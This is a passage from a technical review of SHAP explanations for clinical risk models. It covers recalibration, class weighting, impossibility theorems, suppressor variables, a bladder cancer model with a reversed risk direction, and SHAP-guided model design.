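Before recalibration, lactate has a SHAP value of 13 percentage points and age has 9. After recalibration each has 5, because neither predictor alone moves the patient past the point where the recalibrated risk rises, but both together do. With a more varied background dataset, recalibration can also reverse the order of two predictors.

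The ranking of patients is more robust to recalibration. In *Broader factors associated with current adolescent overweight/obesity status in YRBSS 2023*, an analysis of a survey of American teenagers, isotonic recalibration of a random forest "largely preserved" the ranking of predicted probabilities, although the threshold chosen for screening moved from 0.428 to 0.304. Even when recalibration preserves the ranking of people, it may still change the ranking of predictors within one person's explanation.

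Brown and colleagues tried both logistic recalibration and isotonic regression and got the same Brier score to three decimal places, with almost the same intercept and slope. They preferred logistic recalibration because it has only two parameters and is less likely to overfit a small calibration set. It also makes the log-odds explanation easy to update, so it is the more convenient choice when both methods calibrate equally well.

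The rule also fails on the probability scale, even after logistic recalibration. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out, for loan defaults, that averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds generally give different results. The intercept a therefore no longer cancels.

In the intensive care example, suppose the only error is in the intercept, so a = −1 and b = 1. The log-odds SHAP values do not change. If the background is a single reference patient, however, the baseline falls from 10% to 4% and the prediction from 60% to 35%, so the three probability SHAP values add up to 32 percentage points instead of 50.

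Changing the intercept can reverse the sign of a probability-scale SHAP value. In Kumar and Chandran's two-predictor model, a patient with average values of both predictors has log-odds SHAP values of zero. The patient's probability SHAP values are positive if the model's average log-odds is above zero and, by symmetry, negative if it is below. If the two predictors' contributions to the log-odds have standard deviations of 2 and 1, lowering the intercept so that the average log-odds falls from +1 to −1 changes the first predictor's probability SHAP value from about +7 to −7 percentage points for the same patient and coefficients.

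Differences between the scales also appear in summaries of whole datasets. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows beeswarm plots of the same model in log-odds and in probabilities, and the predictors rank differently in the two plots. Anyone who wants to explain a recalibrated probability should therefore run SHAP on the model and the recalibration formula combined.

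### Class weighting and the endometrial cancer model

Class weighting is a common cause of miscalibration. When few patients have the outcome, an algorithm can achieve high accuracy by predicting that nobody has it. Class weighting counteracts this by making each patient with the outcome count more during training. Balanced weights make the groups with and without the outcome count equally, as if half of all patients had the outcome, so the predicted risks rise.

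The size of the error is predictable. Gültürk and Genç's second model used age, blood albumin and the tumour marker CA-125, and 48 of its 181 women had high-grade tumours. Balanced weights make each of these 48 women count 133/48 = 2.77 times as much as a woman with a low-grade tumour. If a model fits the weighted data well, its predicted odds are 2.77 times the true odds, which adds 1.02 to each woman's predicted log-odds. A true risk of 10% becomes 24%, and a true risk of 26.5%, the average, becomes 50%.

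The observed errors were close to this, with calibration intercepts of −0.97 for the clinical model and −1.02 for the one based on blood counts. In the subgroup with endometrioid tumours, the most common type, high-grade disease was rarer and the intercepts were about −2. Gültürk and Genç saw that the intercepts matched the log-odds of the outcome's frequency in each group, and identified class weighting as the cause.

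The clinical model ranked patients moderately well, with an AUC of 0.687 (0.590 to 0.772), but its Brier score was 0.225, worse than the 0.195 from giving every woman the average risk. Logistic recalibration reduced the model's score to 0.177. It also brought the intercept to 0 and the slope to 1, but that was bound to happen because the researchers fitted and assessed the recalibration on the same predictions. The 0.177 is probably somewhat optimistic for the same reason.

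Before recalibration the slope was 1.58, so the risks were too moderate as well as too high. Correcting the slope would increase this model's log-odds SHAP values by 58%. The blood-count model had a slope of 0.03, so the same correction would reduce a SHAP value of 0.425 to 0.013. The predictors would keep their ranking, but the axis would show that they hardly change the risk. This is a good reason to print the units on a SHAP plot as well as the order of the predictors.

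In women with endometrioid tumours, the clinical model had a calibration slope of −5.49 and an AUC of 0.390 (0.257 to 0.524), so it tended to rank women with high-grade tumours below the others. Logistic recalibration with a negative slope b reverses the ranking of patients and the sign of every log-odds SHAP value. Recalibration still improved the Brier score from 0.250 to below 0.102, the score for predicting the average. The subgroup had only 17 high-grade tumours, so the reversal is probably noise, and a model in this state needs replacing rather than recalibrating.

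Correcting the average risks did not make the model useful either. Gültürk and Genç calculated its net benefit, which is the proportion of patients correctly selected for treatment minus a penalty for those selected unnecessarily. The decision threshold sets the size of the penalty. At a 10% threshold, the recalibrated model had a net benefit of 0.183, the same as performing the more extensive operation on everyone.

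The study's calibration results are for an elastic net, a type of logistic regression that shrinks its coefficients to limit overfitting, but its SHAP values are for a separate tree model that the researchers fitted to all the data for explanation only. Age ranked first in both models, but albumin ranked second in the tree model and a distant third in the elastic net, where its standardised coefficient was −0.086 compared with +0.248 for CA-125. A reader who used the SHAP plot to explain the recalibrated risk would be misled about where that risk came from.

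An earlier version of the analysis contained an error that neither SHAP nor calibration was likely to expose. One variable's high rank was stable and clinically plausible. When the researchers checked the original coding, they found that a value they had read as a negative test result meant that nobody had requested the test. Doctors had mostly skipped the test for tumours that were evidently of other types, and nearly all of those tumours were high-grade. The variable therefore helped predict grade in these data, and predicted risks could have matched observed risks despite the error.

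### An early comparison in diabetes screening

*Local Interpretability of Calibrated Prediction Models* (Kocbek et al., 2020) was among the first papers to compare explanations of a clinical model before and after recalibration. The data came from a European survey of people aged 50 or older, in which 1,360 of 16,363 participants developed type 2 diabetes over about ten years. The model was a LASSO, a regression that can shrink coefficients to zero. Recalibration brought the predicted risks much closer to the observed frequencies and left the AUC unchanged at 0.702.

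They then looked at one 59-year-old man who developed diabetes. In a plot made with iBreakDown, a method that adds predictors in a single order, the five most important predictors stayed the same after recalibration, but body mass index fell from sixth to outside the top ten. Body mass index also appeared in only one of the two SHAP plots, although the article is inconsistent about which one.

As derived above, a straight-line recalibration cannot reorder exact SHAP values on the scale where the line applies. The article describes the recalibration only as "a linear regression model". The change in order may therefore have come from explaining probabilities after a recalibration on another scale, or from random error in the estimated SHAP values, but which of these happened cannot be determined from one patient's plots.

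The researchers preferred the uncalibrated model for this man because they regarded his body mass index of 28 as a serious risk factor. They gave the explanation priority over the outcomes, even though the calibrated model's risks were more accurate. A model can rank a familiar risk factor highly and still estimate the risk wrongly. A low rank for body mass index also doesn't mean that it is harmless, since other predictors in the model may carry the same information.

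### Calibration on altered inputs

Recalibration normally uses real patient records, but SHAP also runs the model on altered records, in which reference values replace some of the predictors. A model that is well calibrated on the real records can be badly calibrated on the altered ones. In *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) argue that miscalibration on altered records distorts explanations, and propose a correction called ReCalX.

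A patient record with altered values has no outcome, so calibration on altered inputs needs a definition. Decker and colleagues use the outcome of the real patient. Suppose the software keeps each patient's age and lactate and replaces all other values with averages. If the model is calibrated for those two predictors, 30% of the patients who then get a prediction of 30% have the outcome.

Their main theoretical result concerns global importance. They define the predictive power of a set of predictors as the reduction in the model's average loss when those predictors are known instead of altered. The loss for each patient is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. They prove that

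predictive power = baseline bias + information − calibration error

The information term measures how much information the restricted model's predictions carry about the outcome. The baseline bias measures how far the prediction with all predictors altered is from the outcome's overall frequency. Because of the last term, a set of informative predictors can look unimportant if the model is overconfident when given only those predictors.

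They also give a bound for individual explanations, but it is too loose to be of practical use. It limits the average squared difference between the actual SHAP values and those from a perfectly calibrated model to

2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 × log(1/δ))

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. For a 95% guarantee, δ is 0.05 and the second term alone is about 4.9. SHAP values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the average squared difference can never exceed 4. The bound would therefore hold even if calibration had no effect, and the case for individual explanations depends on the experiments.

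ReCalX builds on temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by one number, the temperature. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is logistic recalibration with a = 0 and b = 1/temperature. ReCalX estimates a separate temperature for each of ten levels of alteration, from almost no inputs replaced to almost all. Fitting used 200 validation examples, with ten altered versions of each at every level. The SHAP calculation then uses the temperature for the proportion of inputs replaced.

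The first experiments used three image classifiers, with parts of each picture replaced by black pixels. ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error by 85% to 96%. The researchers then compared explanations of 200 images with the regions that people had marked as important for identifying the object. For SHAP, the rank correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240 in one classifier, from 0.126 to 0.172 in another and from 0.196 to 0.221 in the third. Agreement with people is only weak evidence of a better explanation, because a classifier may rely on the background of a picture.

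Decker, Tresp and Buettner addressed that weakness in a longer paper, *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025). It adds two kinds of neural network trained on tabular data, which are closer to clinical risk models. The main results cover four datasets (Electricity, Covertype, Credit and Pol), with average values replacing the unknown inputs. ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error in all eight combinations of network and dataset, by 7% to 92%. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted to unaltered data, increased that error in seven of the eight. Better calibration on real cases can therefore come with worse calibration on the inputs that SHAP uses.

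To test the explanations, the researchers removed the highest-ranked predictors, retrained the network without them and measured how much its loss increased. The increase should be larger if the ranking identifies the predictors that matter. On the electricity data, removing the top three predictors increased the loss by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original one. Where the rankings differed on the four datasets, removing the predictors ranked highest by ReCalX consistently increased the loss more. This is better evidence than agreement with people, but retraining measures which predictors are useful in the data and does not directly show which ones the original network was using.

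None of the four datasets is clinical, and none of the models is a tree ensemble. The experiments replaced unknown predictors with one fixed value, whereas clinical studies often average the model's output over many background patients. That average may be better or worse calibrated. ReCalX also changes what SHAP explains. It applies a different correction to each level of alteration, so the simple rule with a single b no longer holds and predictors can change rank. For now, ReCalX is a method to try in research on clinical models, and recalibration on real patients comes first.

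### Validate, recalibrate, then explain

The first step is to test the model on patients whose data were not used to develop it. Calibration needs checking even when the AUC is high. In *Individualized Prediction of Recurrence Following Uterine-Preserving Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair*, several models discriminated well but had calibration intercepts so far from 0 that their predicted risks would need recalibration before clinical use. If the AUC is compatible with 0.5, SHAP is of little use except to find out what went wrong.

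Recalibration comes next and requires separate data. Brown and colleagues set aside 124,146 visits from the training years to fit the recalibration and assessed the result on visits from 2024. Smaller studies can use cross-validation, in which each patient's prediction comes from a model fitted without that patient. In either case, the recalibrated model needs another check because recalibration can fail. One bladder cancer model's predicted risks were still wrong after recalibration.

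Researchers should calculate SHAP values only after checking calibration, and for the model that clinicians will use. Brown and colleagues recommend using the recalibrated probabilities whenever the prediction is treated as a clinical risk, but their SHAP plots explain the original CatBoost model. Correcting log-odds plots requires only multiplying the SHAP values by a constant and updating the baseline.

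The mismatch matters more when one screen shows both numbers. Lin, Lin and Gao (2026), in *Explainable machine learning for preoperative prediction of acute kidney injury*, trained their model after duplicating patients with kidney injury in the data, which inflates predicted risks as class weighting does. In the 184 patients kept for comparison, the raw risk averaged 25.9%, while 8.7% had kidney injury. Logistic recalibration lowered the average to 9.3%. Their web application displays the recalibrated risk, but the SHAP values explain the raw one. For a typical patient, a waterfall plot would end at almost three times the displayed risk.

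A model for blood clots before leg fracture surgery has the same problem, but it is harder to correct. In *Machine learning prediction of deep vein thrombosis before staged surgery*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) used Beta calibration, a three-parameter curve that is generally not a straight line on the log-odds scale. In 106 validation patients, 16 of whom had clots, it moved the calibration intercept from −0.83 to −0.13 and the slope from 0.50 to 1.43, so risks that had been too extreme became too moderate. A raw risk of 9.4% became 13.7%, although the raw risks were too high on average. The application shows both the raw and calibrated risks, but the SHAP values are for the raw probability. Multiplying them all by one number cannot convert them to SHAP values for the calibrated risk, so the researchers would have to run SHAP again on the model and the calibration curve together.

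A simple way to catch all of these mismatches is to add the SHAP values to the baseline for a few patients, convert the total to a probability if it is in log-odds, and compare it with the risk the clinician sees. If the two differ by more than rounding or sampling error, the explanation belongs to another version of the model. A hospital needs to repeat this test whenever it recalibrates the model for its own patients.

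## What a SHAP explanation says about the model and the patient

A waterfall plot for one patient shows a bar of +5 percentage points for her potassium level. The bar is evidence that the model used her potassium. A reader would need different evidence to conclude that the prediction would fall if her potassium were normal, that she would be safer if a doctor corrected it, or that potassium is part of the biology of her disease.

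| Conclusion | Subject | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model relied on her potassium | Model | SHAP value, relative to the background data |
| The prediction would fall at normal potassium | Model | Running the model again with a normal value |
| She would do better if treated | Patient | A trial, or an observational study designed to estimate the treatment's effect |
| Potassium matters biologically | Disease | Experiments and studies in independent data |

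An input that the model ignores always has an exact marginal SHAP value of zero, so a non-zero value proves that the output depends on that input for at least some combinations of input values. A value of zero does not prove that the model ignored the input, because an input that the model uses can also get zero.

### A SHAP value of zero

Suppose a model uses only potassium to predict the risk of death, and a third of the background patients have low levels, a third normal and a third high. The baseline is the average of the three predicted risks, 20%. With a single predictor, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the baseline.

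| Potassium | Predicted risk | SHAP value (points) | Change in prediction at normal potassium (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | +10 | −20 |
| Normal | 10% | −10 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 0 | −10 |

In a model that uses only potassium, a patient with high potassium has a SHAP value of zero because her predicted risk equals the average. Her predicted risk would still halve if her potassium were normal.

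A different background solves the problem in this example. If all the background patients had normal potassium, the baseline would be 10% and her SHAP value would be +10, which is how many points her prediction would fall if her potassium were normal. When predictors reinforce one another, changing the background this way no longer makes the SHAP value equal the fall in the prediction. In the intensive care example, replacing only the patient's lactate with the background patients' levels lowers the average prediction by 20 points, but lactate's SHAP value is 14.67 because that average also includes orders of adding predictors where lactate raises the prediction by less.

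Researchers have made this mistake in published work. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether anyone could do better with a cleverer way of reading the values. They imagine a user who sees the SHAP value for one predictor and has to decide between two ways the model might behave near the patient's own value. The output might rise as the predictor increases, for example, or it might fall. The user can apply any rule to the SHAP value. Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the rule detects each behaviour, and both are worst cases over all the models that behave that way. The main theorem is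 that, for every rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves equality, with 0.5 for each, so no rule is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The proof works by changing the model far from the patient. This changes the baseline, and therefore the SHAP value, but not the model's behaviour near the patient. The next table illustrates this with the potassium model. The risk stays at 10% for normal potassium and 20% for high potassium, and only the risk for low potassium changes.

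| Risk at low potassium | Baseline | SHAP value at high potassium (points) | Change in prediction at normal potassium (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | +5 | −10 |
| 30% | 20% | 0 | −10 |
| 60% | 30% | −10 | −10 |

The high-potassium patient's SHAP value for potassium can be positive, zero or negative, even though normalising her potassium changes her prediction by the same amount in every row. Her SHAP value can also stay the same when the effect of normalising her potassium changes. If the original model's risks at low and normal potassium are swapped, her SHAP value is still zero, but moving to a normal level now raises her prediction by 10 points.

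The theorem covers SHAP and any other method that meets two conditions. The method's amounts must add up from the baseline to the prediction, and when the model is a sum of one-predictor functions, each predictor's amount must depend only on that predictor's own function. The theorem also requires background data that include some patients outside the neighbourhood of interest, which they nearly always do, and a model from a class flexible enough to change in one region without changing elsewhere, such as neural networks. Linear models lack this flexibility, so the proof does not apply to them, and SHAP values do recover their behaviour.

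The theorem is about worst cases, so it does not show how often SHAP misleads in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues give two further results on that question. The first concerns one-predictor models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the background, the sign of the SHAP value at x = 1 does not match the direction of the curve in 25% to 50% of these models.

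For the second result, the researchers used real data. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, took 20 test cases, and moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range. They then checked whether SHAP values could predict if raising the feature would increase the output. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on the model's local slope did much better on some of the tabular datasets. The experiments included no clinical risk models and no tree ensembles, so the size of the problem in clinical work is uncertain.

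Their remedy is to put the what-if question to the model directly. A doctor who wants to know the prediction at normal potassium can enter a normal value and run the model again. Finding out whether a model responds at all to a predictor takes a few more runs. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, n runs at random values detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ with

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

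and no false alarms. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 92% for one predictor. Testing ten predictors jointly takes about 20,000. Tree models jump at their splits, so the formula does not apply to them, but running the model across a predictor's whole observed range still shows where the prediction changes.

### Predictors that make no difference to this patient

The word "relied" in the first conclusion is open to question. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that SHAP can credit a predictor that plays no part in a patient's result. They call a predictor relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of values that guarantees the output.

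One of their examples translates into a screening rule for kidney disease. The rule flags a patient with diabetes if her urine contains protein, and a patient without diabetes if her blood pressure is high. All eight combinations of these three factors are equally common in the background data, so the baseline is 0.5. The patient in this example has diabetes and high blood pressure but no protein in her urine, so the rule does not flag her.

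Because she has diabetes and no protein in her urine, the model does not flag her, whatever her blood pressure. The SHAP values are −0.25 for diabetes, −0.375 for the urine test and +0.125 for blood pressure. Blood pressure gets a positive value because SHAP also considers the case in which her diabetes status is unknown. In that case, learning that her blood pressure is high raises the chance of a flag from 50% to 75%.

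Huang and Marques-Silva also found the opposite error, relevant predictors with a Shapley value of zero, and report that such problems are not uncommon among the small yes-or-no functions they studied. They conclude that Shapley values are inadequate for explaining predictions. That conclusion is too strong for risk models. A model with hundreds of trees rarely gives exactly the same probability after an input changes, so almost every predictor would be relevant under their definition, and separating relevant from irrelevant predictors would be of little use. Their example still shows what the first conclusion means. A SHAP value reflects how the model treats the patient compared with the background patients, so it can depend on branches of the model that her own record never reaches.

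### Explanation Cards and the case for additive models

Many papers include dependence plots, which show a predictor's SHAP values against the predictor's own values, with one dot per patient. These plots make it easy to read the trend as the effect of changing the predictor. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) test that interpretation on public heart disease data in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*.

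SHAP values that rise with age across patients don't show that one patient's predicted risk would rise with age. The researchers give the example of a 43-year-old patient whose age has a SHAP value of −0.22 on the score of a gradient-boosted model with 100 trees of depth 3. Most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1, and the values rise with age, so a doctor would naturally infer that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. For another patient, the researchers plotted the 50 most similar people and again found SHAP values that rose with age, but when they increased only that patient's age and ran the model again, the prediction fell.

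The two results are compatible because a dependence plot shows only one of the terms that add up to the prediction. Changing a patient's age can also change the SHAP values of her other predictors. For instance, among the similar patients with chest pain during exercise, the SHAP value for that symptom varied from 0.3 to 0.5, so it depended on something other than the symptom. The plots were even less stable in a random forest with trees of unlimited depth, where some patients of the same age and otherwise similar records had SHAP values of opposite signs for age.

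An Explanation Card is a short document that accompanies the SHAP values and lists the conclusions that hold for a given patient. The software finds the 50 most similar patients and plots their SHAP values for each predictor. It then varies that predictor for each of these patients, runs the model again, and draws the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as two dotted lines. If the lines are close together, the trend in the plot is a fair guide to what would happen to the prediction if the predictor changed, but if they are far apart, the card includes a warning to the doctor not to use the plot in that way. Most of this information comes from the extra model runs, so the card is in effect a what-if analysis printed next to the SHAP values. Günther and colleagues leave the question of whether cards reduce misreading to later studies.

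There is a well-known reply to these criticisms, which is to use an additive model. In such a model, the output is a sum of functions with one predictor each:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_M(x_M)

In an additive model, the marginal SHAP value of predictor j is its term fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the background. That average is the same for everyone, so the difference between two patients' SHAP values for a predictor equals the change in the model's output when the predictor moves from one patient's value to the other's. Boosted trees with a single split each form an additive model, and in the heart disease data the dependence plot from such a model matched the what-if results exactly.

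The reply is correct about the whole curve, but not about a single bar. The potassium model is additive because it has only one predictor. Its curve of +10, −10 and 0 correctly shows that moving from high to normal potassium lowers the predicted risk by 10 points, but the high-potassium patient's own value of zero does not show this. Additivity also depends on the scale. A logistic regression without interactions is additive in log-odds but not in probability, so the reply does not apply to its SHAP values on the probability scale.

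In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of the point about single explanations. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other people that the patient's prediction alone does not. By this definition, one patient's SHAP values are uninformative if we know only that the model is a decision tree with no limit on its depth, or an additive model built from such trees. They become informative if the tree's depth is limited, because a tree with K levels of splits can give at most 2ᴷ different predictions.

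The proof relies on continuous measurements, for which two patients almost never have exactly the same value. Clinical data contain many yes-or-no predictors, for which thousands of patients have the same value, so the negative result does not apply directly. The positive result doesn't either, because it concerns a single shallow tree, and a boosted model that adds up thousands of such trees is far more flexible.

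A model that is not additive overall may still be nearly additive among similar patients. Günther and colleagues show in the Explanation Cards article that if each SHAP value has an average variance of at most ε once its own predictor is fixed, then an additive model fits the original with a mean squared error of at most M²ε, where M is the number of predictors. With 10 predictors and a typical variation of 0.01 in each SHAP value, ε is 0.0001 and the typical error is at most 0.1. On the probability scale that would be 10 percentage points, so small variations in individual SHAP values can add up to an error that matters to a patient.

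### From the prediction to the patient

Running the model again with a lower lactate value would reduce the intensive care patient's predicted risk. This shows how the model responds to lactate, but not what treatment would do. A drug that cleared lactate from her blood without restoring the oxygen supply to her tissues would also reduce her predicted risk, but it might not help her.

A predictor can even have a large SHAP value without being associated with the outcome at all. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which improve a prediction only by removing irrelevant variation from another predictor. Its example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age, in a population where blood pressure rises with age. Suppose typical blood pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and only the excess over that level affects the disease, by 0.05 on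 the log-odds scale per unit. The correct model is then

log-odds = constant + 0.05 × blood pressure − 0.025 × age

An 80-year-old woman has a blood pressure of 140, which is typical for her age. If the background patients have an average age of 60 and an average blood pressure of 130, her SHAP values are +0.5 for blood pressure and −0.5 for age. The plot seems to show that her high blood pressure is dangerous and her old age protects her, yet her risk is average and age has no association with the disease in this population. The model is an ordinary logistic regression, so this mistake can happen even when a model is additive. Readers also need to know how the predictors relate to one another and to the disease, which SHAP does not show.

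Some clinical papers use SHAP values to draw conclusions about treatment and the causes of disease. *An interpretable knee replacement risk assessment system for osteoarthritis patients* describes a survival model with 14 predictors and an average AUC of 0.807 for knee replacement within four years. It recommends that doctors use individual patients' SHAP values when "designing treatments", and it averages the values over patients "to decipher the aetiology" of the disease. But the model was not built to estimate treatment effects. It also predicts an operation, which depends on the decisions of patients and surgeons as well as the state of the joint, so a predictor could rank highly because it affects those decisions.

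A more defensible use of SHAP in biology is to suggest what to study next. Komatsu (2026) argues in *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* that SHAP can pick out relationships that a conventional analysis of one variable at a time would miss, but that these are associations within a model. Researchers should treat them as hypotheses and test them in independent data.

### A bladder cancer model with the risk reversed

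*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, October 2026) showed how a model can pass the usual checks while responding to disease severity in the opposite direction from what doctors expect. The study used data from BOXIT, a trial at 51 British sites that enrolled 472 patients whose bladder cancer had not grown into the muscle. It excluded 37 patients who had no recurrence but less than two years of follow-up. Of the remaining 435, 153 had a recurrence.

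They fitted an XGBoost model with 18 predictors. For seven of these, published risk systems indicate which direction should be worse: tumour stage, grade, number and diameter, the rate of earlier recurrences, age, and carcinoma in situ, a flat, high-grade cancer in the bladder lining. In a direction test, they changed one of the seven to the next-worse value found in the data for each patient, kept everything else the same, and checked whether the predicted risk fell. They repeated this over 50 rounds of cross-validation.

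The table shows how often the predicted risk fell. It also shows how often the signed SHAP values pointed in the wrong direction, before and after the researchers corrected the model.

| Predictor made worse | Predicted risk fell | SHAP direction wrong, original model | SHAP direction wrong, corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 94.7% | 2.1% |
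| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 91.3% | 0.4% |
| Age | 40.0% | 38.9% | 10.8% |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 10.8% | 5.5% |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Rate of earlier recurrences | 7.6% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Some of the falls were large. Raising the stage by one level lowered one patient's predicted risk by 21.8 percentage points.

The model had learned a real pattern in the data. Cancer returned in 45.1% of patients with stage Ta tumours, which are confined to the bladder lining, and in 28.4% of those with T1 tumours, which have grown into the tissue beneath. Abbas and colleagues think the most likely reason is that doctors treated the more advanced cancers more aggressively, but they could not test this directly because the trial had no measure of treatment intensity that was independent of severity. They also cite evidence that stage and grade predict progression and death in patients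 on long-term BCG (an immune treatment given into the bladder), while the number of tumours and earlier recurrences predict recurrence. It may therefore be too simple to expect more recurrence at a higher stage.

The paper's main evidence that the model did more than copy the data is its result for the number of tumours. Patients with more tumours had more recurrence in the trial, yet the predicted risk fell in 19.7% of tests. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test counts a fall of any size, and an association across all patients can differ from the association when the other 17 predictors stay fixed. The dataset was also smaller than the 1,454 patients that a standard sample-size calculation requires for a model with 18 predictors, so some of these falls are probably noise.

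#### The correction

To correct the model, the researchers refitted it with monotonic constraints. These prevent a worse value of a chosen predictor from lowering the predicted risk while the other inputs stay the same, so they removed every reversal. The average AUC was 0.718 before and 0.723 after, a difference compatible with chance (p = 0.47), so measuring discrimination did not reveal the problem.

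Calibration did not reveal the reversal either. The original model's calibration slope was 1.13, and there were 20% fewer recurrences than it predicted, which looks like ordinary overestimation. Logistic recalibration brought the slope to 1.00 but could not remove the reversal, because recalibration with a positive slope never changes which of two risks is lower.

In the constrained model, stage, grade and carcinoma in situ dropped to 17th, 15th and 18th of the 18 predictors by mean absolute SHAP, and the model reached the same AUC using mostly other information. Stage ranks low because the constraint ruled out the only pattern found for it in the data, so its rank is not evidence that tumour stage hardly matters in bladder cancer.

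Whether to impose the constraint depends on where the model will be used. A hospital that treats advanced tumours less aggressively than the trial sites did could see more recurrences among the patients the original model rated as safer. If treatment is the same, the reversed pattern may still predict correctly. Both versions had an AUC of 0.721 on sites left out of the fitting. The researchers have not yet tested either version in patients from outside the trial, and they do not claim that the constraint estimates a causal effect.

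#### Did SHAP miss it?

Abbas and colleagues state that SHAP, discrimination and calibration all failed to reveal the reversal. For SHAP, this is true of the plots most readers would see. Stage and carcinoma in situ were outside the top ten predictors in both versions of the model, so they did not appear in the beeswarm plots, and an importance bar chart does not show sign. A waterfall plot would not have helped much either. For one 76-year-old patient with a predicted risk of 27.0%, the original model's bars for grade and stage were −0.6 and +0.5 percentage points, too small to attract attention.

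The SHAP values for stage, however, had the wrong sign in 94.7% of cases in the original model and 2.1% in the constrained one. The rank correlation between stage and its SHAP values went from −0.85 to +0.88. Plotting the SHAP values for stage against stage itself would have shown the reversal immediately, but the usual top-ten summary left it out.

A direction test is still the better check. SHAP flagged fewer of the problems with tumour diameter and tumour number than the test did. It also raised false alarms for age in 10.8% of cases in the constrained model, where a higher age cannot lower the prediction. However, the test changes one value at a time, which can create records that no real patient would have, and someone must decide in advance which direction is worse.

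A simpler model would have made the fault easier to find. Logistic regression on the same data reversed 41.1% of the tests, almost as many as XGBoost's 47.5%. But its coefficient for carcinoma in situ was negative in all 50 rounds, and a clinician could have seen that in the equation.

### Where SHAP is useful

SHAP is most useful for finding things to check, such as leakage, which occurs when a predictor contains information that became available only because of the outcome. In the bladder cancer trial, patients whose cancer returned early had shorter courses of their first treatment, so the number of doses partly reflected the recurrence the model was meant to predict. The researchers removed dose counts before fitting the model. If they had overlooked this problem, an unexpectedly high SHAP rank for dose count would have been a good reason to check how and when the trial recorded it.

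An implausible predictor near the top of the ranking deserves the same scrutiny. It might be a coding error, a marker of which hospital the patient attended, or an image watermark that happens to correlate with the disease. It might also be a harmless suppressor, like age in the blood pressure example, so a surprising rank is a reason to investigate the predictor, not to delete it. A plausible ranking does not show that the model is sound.

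Researchers can also use SHAP to design a simpler model and then judge it on its own performance. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) did this for falls and related injuries, using the records of 220,341 Scottish adults aged 50 or older, of whom 8,489 had such an event within a year. They fitted a random survival forest, a tree ensemble for time-to-event data. They then used its SHAP values to decide which predictors to drop from a Cox model, the standard regression for such data, and where to add curves or interactions.

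A preprint by Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, describes an earlier version of the procedure. This version drops a predictor if the upper confidence limit of its mean absolute SHAP is below a small threshold. It adds a curve for a predictor if the correlation between the predictor's values and its SHAP values is weaker than 0.1. To find interactions, it splits patients into groups, for example at age 65, and tests whether the SHAP values of other predictors differ between the groups.

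In the published study, the method removed 15 of 59 candidate predictors. It added curves for age, frailty, body mass index and area deprivation, and interactions between age and four other predictors, including stroke and osteoporosis. The C-index, a version of the AUC for time-to-event data, rose by 0.004 (0.001 to 0.007), from 0.715 to 0.719. A gain of that size is unlikely to matter to patients. The calibration slope was practically the same, at 0.962 compared with 0.961.

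The benefit was clearer when the researchers started from all 409 available predictors:

| | Cox model with all predictors | Cox model guided by SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 423 | 129 |
| C-index | 0.713 | 0.722 |
| Calibration slope | 0.846 | 0.952 |

The full model's slope of 0.846 is a typical sign of overfitting. The guided model had less than a third as many parameters and a slope much closer to 1.

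The rules for turning SHAP values into a model design are rough. In the potassium example, risk is lowest at normal levels, a pattern that needs a curve. But with low, normal and high potassium coded as 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between the level and its SHAP value is −0.5, so the preprint's rule would not add a curve. The number of interactions also differed between versions, from 221 recommended in the preprint, which used a somewhat different cohort, to four in the published model that started from 59 predictors. A poor suggestion does limited damage in this kind of work, because the researchers test the resulting Cox model on patients whose data were not used to choose its terms.

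## Testing whether an explanation is stable

SHAP can rank a patient's predictors differently each time a developer runs it, even when the model and the patient stay the same. The ranking can change further if the developer refits the model or changes the model type. An explanation is stable if it stays the same across reruns, refits or model types, so developers have to specify which of these a stability test covers.

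### Where the changes come from

One reason an explanation can change is that Kernel SHAP samples predictor sets at random. A developer can avoid this by using TreeSHAP or, with few predictors, by trying every set. *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods* compared Kernel SHAP with exact calculations for models that predict whether a compound acts on a biological target. The two gave similar overall patterns of importance for a random forest, but not in the other three cases. Sampling may not explain all of the difference, since exact methods can also treat unknown inputs differently.

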